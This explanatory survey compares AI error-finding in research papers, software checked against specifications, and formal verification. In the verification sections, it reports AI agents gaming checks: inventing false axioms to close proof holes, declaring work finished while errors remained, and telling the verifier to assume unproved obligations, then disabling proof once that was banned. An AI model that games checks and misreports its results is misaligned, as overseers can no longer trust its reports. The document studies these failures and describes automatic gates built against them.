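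People couldn't use those clues. Eight experienced computer scientists scored 27.5% without the paper and 65.0% with all of it. On the same questions in ordinary prose, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.8% with the whole paper and 70.1% without it, so its higher score doesn't show that it read the paper better than people did. With structured options and the whole paper, it scored 37.8%. People answered only the prose version and read the original PDFs, so we can't tell from this test how far the models were behind them. All 21 models also date from 2025 or earlier.

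### High precision with many misses

Bianchi and colleagues built a checker in which one copy of GPT-5 looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between a claim and a reported result. A second copy re-examines each reported mistake and removes those it considers false alarms. Neither copy comments on matters of judgement such as novelty or the choice of experiments.

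The checker's 83.2% precision is based on 316 reports from 60 published papers. The researchers chose only papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, meaning one that might change a result or mislead a typical reader. Precision could be different on papers with only minor flags. The people who judged the reports had also built the checker.

To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written. The checker caught 60.0% of the errors on average over three runs. It found 66.7% of those in mathematics and formulas, 61.9% in tables and figures, 55.9% in text and 53.8% in cross-references. Nguyen and colleagues, however, found that small changes to formulas were the hardest to catch, so models may not be especially good at checking formulas.

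GPT-5 found 39.1% of the errors in FLAWS and 60.0% in this test. The results differ because Xi and colleagues removed the errors that a model found easily, while Bianchi and colleagues deliberately included simple ones such as miscalculations and wrong citations. Neither figure therefore measures GPT-5's recall in general.

Bianchi and colleagues then ran the checker on 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues, and it reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. If the measured precision and recall both applied there, 100 papers would produce the following totals:

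- 466 reports, of which about 388 are correct and 78 are false alarms;
- about 646 real mistakes in the papers, because 388 is 60% of 646;
- about 258 real mistakes that the checker never mentions.

Precision can be high while recall is low because precision is the share of reports that are correct, and the 258 missed mistakes were never reported. By removing doubtful reports, the second copy of GPT-5 can raise precision when it discards false ones, but it lowers recall when it discards true ones.

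An informal trial by a mathematician had similar results. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five, including one in a proof of his own. Precision was perfect, but on a tiny sample. The AI reported no mistakes in the other papers, and nobody knows how many of those reports are wrong.

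Precision can fall sharply when a reviewer may call anything an error. A project on Casey Handmer's website used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit astrophysics papers and announced 872 major errors, nearly all from a close examination of 659 papers. For *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of them. The first on the list concerned a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations, which Torrey thought was generous but supported by evidence, and therefore not an error. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 are the AI's own mistakes, though a handful of examples can't establish the precision of the whole list. Bianchi and colleagues avoided such disputes by restricting their checker to mistakes with a clear right answer.

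It also matters how serious a reported error is. Of the 263 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed, people considered 86 substantive and the checker considered 76 substantive, with 62 in both groups. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a test based on issues in mathematics papers, observes that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, since either may involve only a couple of symbols.

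### Errors that authors later admitted

Corrections and retractions give a direct but partial way to estimate recall on naturally occurring errors. Jayaram and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 29 known errors in equations or proofs, all of which had led to a correction or retraction. The errors come from 26 mathematics and computer science papers in SPOT, a public collection of papers with known errors. With a single request, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%). Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which uses the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

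PAT divides a paper into themed segments and spends more computation on the difficult ones. Separate agents examine each segment with the full paper as context. Another agent then merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch references to papers or theorems that don't exist. For one paper on Banach spaces, a review produced with a single request accepted a false claim, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

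With only 29 errors, the 95% confidence interval for PAT runs from about 73% to 98%. The collection was public, so the model may have seen some of the papers and news of their retraction. Jayaram and colleagues argue that a single AI check of every new preprint would have caught more than half of these errors before submission. Their argument assumes that an author would have recognised the right complaint among the others, but they don't report what share of the complaints in this test were correct.

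Collections of papers with known errors can give only a minimum for precision, because a report of any other genuine error counts as a false alarm. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), for example, scores reports this way on 100 mathematics papers whose authors later corrected a flawed result.

*Proofreader* (Ward, Vanderbilt University, 2026) presents a tool for authors to check proofs before submission. It documents one success in detail instead of giving overall rates. The tool uses Claude to audit each proof. A separate agent then writes and runs short programs to look for a counterexample, another defends the paper, and a third acts as arbiter. The defender does not see the auditor's detailed reasoning, so it can't simply repeat that reasoning.

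The documented error is in a published method for scheduling jobs on a processor. The method describes the schedule with a set of equations and inequalities, and declares that the jobs can meet their deadlines if a solver can satisfy all of them. The variable x₁₂ is 1 if job 1 runs before job 2 and 0 otherwise, and x₂₁ records the opposite order. The paper required

x₁₂ + x₂₁ ≤ 1.

This prevents both orders from holding at once, but it also lets both variables be 0, in which case neither job comes first. The conditions that should enforce the deadlines then have no effect.

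Proofreader produced a minimal example with two jobs that each take 3 units of time and must both finish by time 5. The second job finishes at time 6, so no valid schedule exists, but setting both variables to 0 still satisfies the published formulas. Replacing "≤" with "=" fixes the method.

The original author has since acknowledged the problem in a list of errata, though he describes it through a related symptom. Ward writes that the list did not include it when Proofreader first ran. But a corrected version had appeared in someone else's dissertation in 2020, so the fix may have been in the model's training data.

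Ward also ran early versions on much of the published work of several researchers in his field, and the tool flagged many more candidate errors. He withholds the totals until experts have checked them, because unconfirmed flags would be misleading. He describes the tool as neither sound nor complete, so it can flag valid proofs and miss flawed ones. Without the totals, the study provides almost no evidence about precision or recall, though one confirmed error is more informative than many unchecked ones.

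### Satisfied authors at STOC 2026

Google offered an early version of PAT to authors preparing papers for STOC 2026, a theoretical computer science conference. In *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, Woodruff said participation was optional and promised that the programme committee would not see the reviews. According to Google's own report, *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025), authors had opted in more than 80% of the submitted papers by the end of the experiment.

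In that report, 97% of the authors who responded found the feedback helpful, and 97% said they would use the tool again. The tool found inconsistent variable names, calculation errors, misapplied inequalities and gaps in proofs. One author described an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", which had made the proof entirely incorrect.

Those percentages measure satisfaction. Jayaram and colleagues later published fuller results from 124 STOC respondents, along with 733 from ICML, where Google ran a similar programme:

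| Authors' answer | STOC | ICML |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Tool found a serious gap in the theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |

At STOC, almost everyone wanted to use the tool again, but only about one respondent in nine reported a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. Most of the satisfaction must come from something else, such as typos, clearer wording or reassurance. More than 40% did not describe the feedback as mostly factual, so many evidently valued a review despite its false statements. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff explain that the participants were experts who could filter out the hallucinations. An engineer implementing somebody else's specification might not be able to.

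The 11.6% is the closest figure to a detection rate, but it can't be read as recall because nobody knows how many of the papers had serious gaps. If 12% did, the tool found nearly all of them, and if 50% did, it missed most. The survey can't distinguish these cases because an author whose faulty proof receives a clean report has no reason to complain. Authors with a memorable experience may also be more likely to respond, and the two programmes received 857 responses for over 4,700 reviewed submissions.

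User votes on individual comments were less favourable to a similar tool, OpenAIReview. Nguyen and colleagues put it online and showed users 27,587 comments. Users voted on only 690 of them, 407 in favour and 283 against. A language model sorted the disliked comments by likely reason and classified 38.5% as false alarms and 17.3% as trivial. It attributed another 22.3% to authors dismissing a correct point, so a dislike doesn't prove that a comment was wrong.

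### Asking for errors instead of a review

Xi and colleagues designed the FLAWS prompt to ask only for errors, rather than for a general review that also covers novelty, importance, clarity and experiments. They based this choice on a 2023 experiment in which Liu and Shah put one deliberate error into each of 13 short computer science papers. GPT-4 struggled to find the errors when asked for a general review and did better when asked specifically for errors. It found seven of the 13, according to *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). Xi and colleagues also cite a similar finding that people may judge each criterion less well when judging several at once.

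That experiment is small and the model is long out of date, but results from 2026 suggest the same thing. Nguyen and colleagues tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It caught 20.7% of planted errors inside a program called 'coarse, which writes an overview and selects the five to ten most important comments. With a single prompt asking for all issues, it caught 31.0%. It caught 55.8% inside OpenAIReview, which gives the model a fixed list of problems to check for in each passage, including inconsistent notation and faulty formulas.

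The explanation seems to be partly attention and partly space. A model that has to assess a paper's importance puts less effort into checking whether the equation in section 4 matches the definition in section 2. Even if it finds a mismatch, an editor choosing the top ten comments may leave it out. The more selective program is therefore a poor choice for finding inconsistencies, though it isn't necessarily worse for an author who wants general advice.

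A model asked to find errors may invent them. Google's researchers therefore avoided simply asking a model to check the SNARG proof. To limit this problem, the OpenAIReview prompt instructs the model to first check whether the surrounding text resolves a concern.

*Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) describes tests of several models on flawed results in economics papers. It concludes that asking a model whether a result is correct will probably not expose a deep error unless a person already suspects where the problem lies. Once someone had pointed to the weak step, the models were excellent at following the argument and doing the algebra. Unlike the other models, ChatGPT Pro repeatedly flagged the relevant problems from the first prompt, and for two of the papers it constructed a valid counterexample and a corrected proof.

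## Code that departs from its specification

A reviewer who compares a program with its specification can read both and also run the program. In the token example, if a programmer shortens the tokens from 26 characters to 16, anyone can discover this by requesting a token and counting its characters.

A reviewer can't tell from the count which text is wrong, though. The programmer may have made a mistake. Or the document may be out of date, and the developers may have known for years that older client programs can store only 16 characters. Often only the people who maintain the program can decide which text to change.

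### Programming exercises with planted conflicts

A programming exercise for students has parts much like those of a specification. The problem statement gives the rules in ordinary language, the template contains unfinished code, the reference solution is a worked example, and the tests decide which answers pass. Dietrich, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Multi-Artifact Consistency Verification for Programming Exercise Quality Assurance*, used language models to check whether such parts agree. In one example, the statement tells students to write a function called calculateTotal, but the template has an empty function called getPrice. Students can't tell whether to complete the existing function or add a new one.

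The researchers took three Java exercises from a German university and made 91 altered copies with 93 planted inconsistencies. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed the alterations, and the researchers edited or discarded them. They then ran four small models three times on every copy. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best balance of precision and recall:

| Planted conflict | Number | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
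| Different names for the same thing | 23 | 63% | 83% |
| Type of value that a function returns | 19 | 80% | 96% |
| Type of a stored value | 17 | 60% | 94% |
| Inputs to a function | 12 | 41% | 100% |
| Which other code may use an item | 12 | 81% | 81% |
| Inputs for creating an object | 10 | 74% | 97% |
| All | 93 | 63% | 91% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had higher recall (95%), but 70% of its reports were false alarms. Even o4-mini raised about one false alarm every two runs. The test included no unaltered exercises, but at that rate a teacher would probably see complaints about many exercises that were fine.

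A recall of 91% is well above most results for research papers, partly because the planted conflicts are easier to find. They all concern names, types and access, which a reader can compare directly, like the 32 and 64 symbols in the token example. None required a calculation or appeared in the tests, so the study doesn't measure whether a model would notice a solution that computes the wrong total.

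Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's reported recall of 91% excludes 42 of its 273 runs, which aborted after the model got stuck in a loop. If the conflicts in those runs count as missed, recall falls to 77%. Dietrich and colleagues warn that such failures could leave unnoticed gaps in coverage, since a teacher might mistake an aborted run for a clean report.

### Network software and its standards

The relevant code in an exercise fits into a single prompt, but in real network software a reviewer may first have to find functions in several files to check one sentence of an RFC. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided this work between two agents in RFCScan (called RFCAudit in some references), the program they describe in *An LLM Agent for Functional Bug Detection in Network Protocols*.

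The indexing agent writes a short summary of every function, combines these into file summaries, and combines those into directory summaries. The detection agent then takes one section of the RFC at a time and follows the summaries down to the functions that should implement it. If it can't reach a conclusion from those functions, it fetches their callers or callees. It criticises its own reasoning before it reports a mismatch.

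One of the bugs was in software for Babel, a protocol that routers use to find paths through a network. RFC 8966 requires a router that has lost every usable route to a destination, but still remembers some it can't currently use, to ask its neighbours for fresh information. The program never checked for remembered routes, so a router could stay cut off from the destination indefinitely. Conventional tools would be unlikely to catch the bug because it didn't cause a crash. The developers have since fixed it.

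RFCScan found 47 previously unknown bugs in software for six protocols, with a precision of 81.9%, and developers had confirmed or fixed 20 of them when the paper was submitted. Zheng and colleagues also tried GitHub's Copilot agent with three models. It found 26 bugs on average, and 77.5% of its reports were false alarms. RFCScan used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while one of the Copilot runs used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a better model doesn't explain RFCScan's better results.

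RFCScan treats the RFC as correct. That is reasonable for most bugs, but Jacobsen and colleagues traced some differences between RPKI programs to flaws in the standards. A developer who resolves such a difference by following the standard may copy its mistake into the code.

A model can also fail to read the code it was given. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a benchmark test in which researchers asked Claude to write a formal specification of part of Etcd, a database that uses a well-known protocol called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which had little to do with Etcd's code. A reviewer that makes this mistake compares the published specification with itself and finds no mismatch. Across leading models, the specifications in this benchmark had nearly perfect syntax but scored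 about 46% on agreement with the real code.

### Testing a suspicion by running the code

RFCScan checks suspected errors by rereading the code. Later agents write and run tests. Park and Yun (2026) start from a known bug and have an agent work out its cause, look for the same cause elsewhere in the program, and run code to check each suspected case.

In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues start from the documentation instead. Their agent reads a function's name, description and comments, and infers a property that should hold for every valid input. A conventional tool then generates many inputs to look for a counterexample. For instance, a function in the NumPy library that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution should return only positive numbers, but the agent's test showed that it sometimes returned negative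 ones. NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

The agent produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 Python packages. It was instructed to write a report only if it was confident that a failed test had revealed a real bug, but when the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports, only 56% were valid, and only 32% were both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. The model then ranked its own reports, and 86% of the top-ranked ones were valid.

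Running a test shows what the code does, but the test's expectation can still be wrong. The agent reported that a function that calculates the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that the result was intended and came from a difference between calendar systems. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is correct.

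### Anthropic's test of four methods

A logic bug doesn't always cause a crash, and it may break a rule that nobody wrote down. For example, compressing a file and then decompressing it should return the original, even if the program's documentation doesn't say so. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs.

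Logic bugs usually lack a reliable mechanical check, so the study uses bugs that people have already fixed. The researchers chose 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine in the SQLite database, eight in a program for PNG images, and four in the compression programs zstd and Brotli (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*).

The model received the code from before the repair and submitted inputs that might trigger the bug. The researchers ran each input on the old and repaired versions. If the results differed, the model had found the bug. It could use any of four methods, depending on the trial:

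- **Agentic code review:** the model explores the code and looks for errors.
- **Informal correctness proof:** the model tries to argue in ordinary language that the code always obeys a rule. A step it can't justify may point to a bug.
- **Fuzzing:** a tool feeds the program large numbers of generated inputs, with help from the model.
- **Symbolic execution:** a tool treats the inputs as unknowns and works out which values would lead to a particular result.

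In the "blind" trials, the model had to infer the rules from the code. In the "informed" trials, the researchers told it which rule the code broke. They ran each method three times per bug and counted a bug as found if any run succeeded. Claude Mythos 5 achieved these results:

| Method | Blind, of 21 | Informed, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
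| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution overstates what the method contributed, because the model found those bugs by reading the code and the tool confirmed only two of them. The two methods that rely most on the model's own reasoning did best. Pogorelec quotes the researchers' explanation that models are good at inferring what code is for, which lets them form and test hypotheses about it.

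Code review found about half the bugs without the rule and all but one with it, which is a strong argument for writing specifications down. But the researchers supplied the exact rule that the code broke. A reviewer working from a full specification might have to check hundreds of rules, most of which the code obeys. The scores with the rule are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what that reviewer would achieve.

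Newer models did much better in the blind code reviews. Of the 21 bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 13. Some of the improvement may come from memory, because the newer models recalled some of the old bugs. Even the best model missed six bugs in three attempts.

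These scores measure recall and don't count false alarms. A model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and an input that triggered nothing didn't lower its score. The study offers some indirect evidence that the models weren't just guessing. They found 316 further bugs in the old versions of the programs, 189 of which were already known or fixed. Anthropic is reporting the other 127 to developers.

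The researchers also found faults in current software. One in macOS let any user take over system files, which only an administrator should control. In Caliptra, an open-source hardware security module, the chip could load firmware that differed from the firmware it had checked. Several dozen faults in the Rust compiler broke the language's guarantees about types, and one let the compiler accept a program that used memory that was no longer valid.

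The largest group was in the eBPF verifier, a part of the Linux kernel that inspects small programs and admits only those that pass its safety checks. More than a hundred faults were found in it through informal proofs. One, present since 2020, caused the verifier to approve programs with a dangerous memory access. The verifier is itself a kind of reviewer, and its users had been relying on approvals that were sometimes wrong.

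### False alarms outside the benchmark

Other work suggests that false alarms can be common when a model has no clear standard for what counts as a bug. Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, studied what happens when models are left to fix programs repeatedly without guidance. The models consistently reported bugs in programs that had none, and they damaged correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones. They often ended up adding and removing the same changes in an endless cycle.

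Maintainers and tool developers also disagree about what counts as a valid report. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, examines Anthropic's programme for finding security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic puts the share of true reports at 94.2%, but the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Both figures could be right, since a maintainer can agree that some code is wrong and still doubt that an attacker could exploit it. VulnCheck also questions how Anthropic handled 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings when calculating its percentage.

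### Seven faults in a cryptography library

Cryptographic code makes unusually precise promises, so a departure from them is easier to recognise. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* reports seven faults that AI found in CIRCL, an experimental library of advanced cryptography from the Internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's developers have fixed all seven. The table lists the guarantee that each fault broke, with the severity ratings from the AI and from Cloudflare:

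| Broken guarantee | AI | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| When several people share a signing key, each receives a correct share | Critical | Low |
| Enough of those shares combine into a valid signature | High | Medium |
| A verifier rejects false claims that two hidden numbers are equal | High | Low |
| The same guarantee, broken by a separate fault | High | Low |
| Nobody can add another person's signature to a combined signature | Medium | High |
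| A mode that requires a secret key in advance refuses to run without one | Medium | Medium |
| Only people who satisfy an access policy can read the message | Critical | Critical |

Several of these faults removed the protection the code was meant to provide. The clearest case is the broken access policy, which let anyone with a key from the system read every message. An ordinary test would not have caught it, because authorised readers could still open their messages. A test would expose the fault only if it checked that unauthorised readers could not open those messages, so someone must first think about what the code should prevent.

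One of the faults in the equality proofs appeared only when two pieces of code, each harmless on its own, worked together. zkSecurity writes that its researchers were most surprised by the models' ability to reason across boundaries between pieces of code.

The fault in combined signatures also shows how a written rule can mislead a reviewer. The method is secure only if all the messages are different, and its rules leave that check to whoever calls the function. The AI noticed that the function didn't check and named the resulting attack, but it lowered its rating because the caller was supposed to do the check. Cloudflare rated the fault high and added the check to the function.

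The AI rated four of the seven faults higher than Cloudflare did and one lower. Part of the disagreement arises because Cloudflare considers the risk to its own services, while a library may have many other users. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a similar pattern in a separate set of 27 AI findings. The severity was wrong for 14 of them and too high for 13 of those. Severity depends on how people deploy the software, which is hard to infer from the source code.

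The seven faults are real, but they don't show how precise the AI was. The models produced many candidates for CIRCL, and zkSecurity's experts checked them before reporting any. The firm has collected over a thousand candidates across more than 200 cryptography projects, and now considers checking them its biggest bottleneck. zkSecurity also sells zkao, the tool that found the broken access policy, so it has a commercial interest in publishing successes.

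The firm's advice about models goes out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 found five of the first six bugs, while GPT-5.3 found one and mostly confirmed the others. A few weeks later, the roles had reversed, and a newer OpenAI model found more of the bugs than the newer Claude.

### Why simple methods worked on code

Anthropic found that simple methods worked best on code, but Dang and colleagues found that models needed a scaffold to search 5G standards reliably. The ability to run code explains only part of this difference.

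The two studies treated false findings differently. The 5G test without a scaffold looked poor because more than half of its findings were not genuine. Anthropic's benchmark would have ignored those, because it ran the old and repaired programs side by side and discarded every unsuccessful guess. A model therefore lost nothing by guessing indiscriminately. That filter works only when somebody has already repaired the bug.

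The methods that did badly in Anthropic's study also have little in common with the 5G scaffold. The scaffold directs the model's own reading, while fuzzing and symbolic execution leave much of the search to another tool. An informal correctness proof, which is more like the scaffold, found one more bug than plain code review when the model knew the rule and three fewer when it didn't, but differences that small could be chance. The study also doesn't rule out all combinations of models and fuzzers. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* advocates one in which the model has to write down its assumptions about the code so that a fuzzer can test them.

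RFCScan reads code without running it, and its structured search raised far fewer false alarms than Copilot's agent. The scaffold had the same advantage on 5G standards, so this is evidence that structured search helps with code as well. By contrast, the agent used by Maaz and colleagues ran its tests but had to infer what the code should do. Nearly half of the reports they reviewed were invalid.

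A clear statement of the correct behaviour may therefore matter more than the ability to run the code. The rule in Anthropic's informed trials provided such a statement, much as the 5G scaffold set a standard for findings. None of these studies separated the two effects, which would require giving the same model the same code and rules, letting it run the code in only half the trials, and counting false alarms as well as bugs.

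## Claims that something has been verified

If engineers can state a program's correct behaviour mathematically, they can sometimes prove that the code meets that statement. Such a proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones somebody tested. In a machine-checked proof, a program has verified each step, so readers needn't trust whoever wrote the proof, human or AI. A company can then call its software "formally verified", which is about the strongest audit claim there is.

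### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A machine-checked proof shows that a written statement follows from written assumptions. The program that checks the steps cannot determine whether the statement expresses what people meant or whether the assumptions are true.

Suppose a token server is promised to issue tokens with 128 bits of strength, and a programmer proves that it returns 16 characters from an alphabet of 32 symbols at every login. Those tokens have at most 80 bits of strength. The proof may still be flawless, because the statement it proves doesn't require 128 bits.

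Now suppose the programmer adds the assumption that any string of 16 characters has a strength of 128 bits. The security claim then has a machine-checked proof but is still false. Assumptions that the checker accepts without proof are called axioms. Every proof needs some, such as basic facts of arithmetic, and people have to make sure they are true.

### Eleven invented axioms

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that made up the axioms it needed. The researchers were developing CryptoProver, a system in which an agent writes proofs about cryptographic software. They tried an early version on curve25519-dalek, a library that the messaging app Signal uses for elliptic-curve calculations.

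The proofs are written for Verus, which verifies Rust programs. Each function has a contract, in which "requires" lists what must be true before the function runs and "ensures" lists what will be true afterwards. Verus turns the contracts into mathematical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver. A developer who hasn't finished a proof can write `admit()` in its place, and Verus then accepts the contract without proof. Developers also use `admit()` to mark axioms they intend to keep.

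The researchers took a copy of the library that people had already verified, replaced every proof with `admit()`, and had the agent fill the 1,178 holes. After 24 runs costing $1,452, the agent reported success on 97.1% of the library's conditions.

A manual audit of the whole library then found that 11 of the "proofs" rested on invented axioms. Ten of these axioms were false for some inputs. The other was true as stated, but the agent had not proved it. Another five proofs worked in their own modules but broke proofs in neighbouring ones.

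All 11 axioms had the same defect, which is that they drew a conclusion about an output without tying that output to the inputs. The most extreme example concerns compression, which turns a point on the curve into a string of bytes. The agent needed to prove that the bytes returned by the function are the compressed form of the point it received. Its axiom had no "requires" part at all, and amounted to this:

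for every point P and every string of bytes s, s = compress(P).

Any proof that uses this axiom reaches the desired conclusion immediately. But the axiom also implies that two different strings, *a* and *b*, both equal compress(P) and therefore equal each other, which is a contradiction. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the axiom could also be used to "prove" any other false claim about the library.

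### Why the total looked good

Verus correctly counts an axiom as an assumption rather than as unfinished work, so an agent can reduce the number of holes by moving an unproved claim into an axiom. In one half-hour run, the agent closed three holes by inventing axioms in a neighbouring file and calling them from the proofs. It judged its success by the output for the module it was working on, which didn't show the invented axioms or the broken neighbouring modules as errors.

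The percentage was also a poor measure of the damage. The 16 bad proofs are about 1.4% of the 1,178 holes, so subtracting them would hardly have changed the headline figure, but even one false axiom can invalidate every result that depends on it.

The rules against adding axioms and breaking other modules appeared only in the agent's prompt. A third rule, that the specification under proof must not change, was enforced by an automatic check and held for all 451 rounds of work. Sun and colleagues conclude that "rules without gates are only suggestions" (a gate is an automatic check). This compares three different rules in a single campaign, so it can't isolate the effect of the check, but the outcome fits their conclusion.

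The model seems to have been capable of the work. Every invented axiom the researchers could trace came from a long session in which the agent kept rereading its own growing history. When they made the model try to prove the 11 axioms as written, it proved none, which was the right result for the ten that were false. In a fresh session, with each output tied to its inputs, it proved corrected versions of all 11 for $45.

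### Eight automatic checks

The finished CryptoProver ignores the agent's own report. It accepts a round of work only if Verus passes and none of eight gates finds a problem:

| How the agent could appear to succeed | What the gate requires |
|---|---|
| Report a proof that is still missing | The number of holes has fallen |
| Invent an axiom | No new axiom names have appeared |
| Weaken the specification under proof | It matches the original byte for byte |
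| Break a proof in another module | Every edited file and the surrounding module still pass |
| Tamper with the verifier's settings or the gates | Those files are unchanged |
| Copy the human proof from the project's history | The agent has not read old source code there |
| Edit files outside the task | Those files are unchanged |
| Use a command that makes Verus skip a proof | The number of such commands has not risen |

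The gate for new axioms compares only names, so an agent could keep an axiom's name and change its statement. In the later experiments, the researchers prevented this by freezing the files that contain the axioms. They acknowledge that the gates stop only the tricks they were written to catch and that an agent might find others.

With the gates in place, the researchers gave CryptoProver a harder task. They supplied the contracts of the library's public functions and a set of trusted facts, and the agent had to write all the intermediate specifications as well as the proofs. It finished in 11.4 hours for $467. Verus verified 2,031 conditions without an error, and the result used 48 axioms, all supplied by the researchers. At one point the agent wrote a false intermediate specification, then corrected it after a machine-checked counterexample exposed the mistake.

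The same model also attempted the task without the gates and supporting tools. It stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117 and reported that it had finished, but seven errors remained. Its last completed checks had covered individual modules, and the check of the whole library was still running when it stopped.

Parts that each pass a separate check can still fail when combined. In a test of parallel work, researchers divided 23 lemmas (intermediate results) from one file among four groups. Eleven passed on their own, but the recombined file failed because some proofs called each other in a loop that had not been shown to end. While the groups worked separately, the verifier, Verus, had let each proof rely on the others' contracts as if they were already proved.

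CryptoProver established that the code does what the contracts describe. Sun and colleagues state that their result doesn't cover whether the contracts are adequate, whether the cryptography is secure, or whether the running time leaks secrets. They also verified an implementation of the cipher ChaCha20 against a formal version of its RFC that people had written and validated. That proof covers the portable version of the code but not the versions for processors with special parallel instructions, so someone who installs the "verified" library may be running code that nobody has proved correct.

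### Faults that survived 49,280 proofs

In the CryptoProver audit, people found that some claimed proofs were not really proofs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports faults that survived even though the proofs were sound. At the German security company secunet, AI agents wrote a collection of security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for proof. The verifier, GNATprove, confirmed all 49,280 proof obligations, which are conditions it derives from the code and its contracts.

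That total combines statements of very different strength. For much of the software, the proofs establish only the absence of run-time errors: the program never reads outside an array, overflows a number or uses a value before setting it. This is worth having, but a program can encrypt with entirely the wrong key and still be free of run-time errors. Functional correctness, which means that the results match a mathematical model, covers a smaller part:

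| Software | Obligations | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 34,820 | Functional correctness for the hash functions, AES and X25519; no run-time errors elsewhere |
| Hash map | 5,039 | Functional correctness |
| Client for the Matrix chat network, with TLS encryption | 3,496 | No run-time errors |
| Certificate authority | 2,696 | Functional correctness for parsing; no run-time errors elsewhere |
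| Software for IPsec virtual private networks | 2,039 | No run-time errors |
| SSH transport | 1,190 | No run-time errors |

About a tenth of the obligations belong to the hash map, whose code a person wrote.

One of the surviving faults was in FrodoKEM, a scheme for two computers to agree on a secret key. One routine packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers, and the parameter set determines how many bits go into each number. The agent's routine always used two bits, which is correct only for the smallest set. GNATprove confirmed every proof obligation, and the code passed the smallest set's official test vectors, which pair inputs with their exact expected outputs. Only the vectors for the larger sets exposed the fault.

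Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. Calling the specification missing would be at least as accurate, because the proofs for FrodoKEM cover only run-time errors, not how many bits belong in a number.

The second fault was in the software for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The two sides first agree on a shared secret K and compute a hash H of their exchange. They then derive several encryption keys, each labelled by a letter X. With ‖ meaning that one value follows another, RFC 4253 requires

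key = HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id),

but the agent's code computed

key = HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id).

The proofs and the opening handshake both succeeded. The handshake doesn't use the derived keys, so the fault appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated without error, since both would have derived the same wrong keys. Philipp warns more generally that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both.

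A reader who compared the code with RFC 4253, which gives the correct formula, could also have caught the transposed fields. GNATprove could not have caught them because nobody had written that formula as a property to prove.

The agents in this project also looked for shortcuts. While working on ML-KEM, another post-quantum scheme, the agent failed to prove some obligations, told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed. Philipp then banned this in the agent's instructions, and the agent stopped doing it but began switching off proof for many pieces of code instead.

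CryptoProver blocks such moves automatically by forbidding any increase in the number of skipped proofs. That rule suits a finished library whose code won't change, but it would have been wrong for Philipp's agents. They were writing new programs, and some of that code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof. A person therefore still decided which exceptions were legitimate.

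### Security properties of Signal's compiled code

None of Philipp's proofs for network protocols concern security itself, but Google DeepMind has since published proofs that do. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's encryption protocol. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a key today can't use it to read older messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again once an attacker has lost control of a device. The proofs are about the machine code that the processor runs, so unlike Philipp's, they don't depend on the compiler having translated the program correctly.

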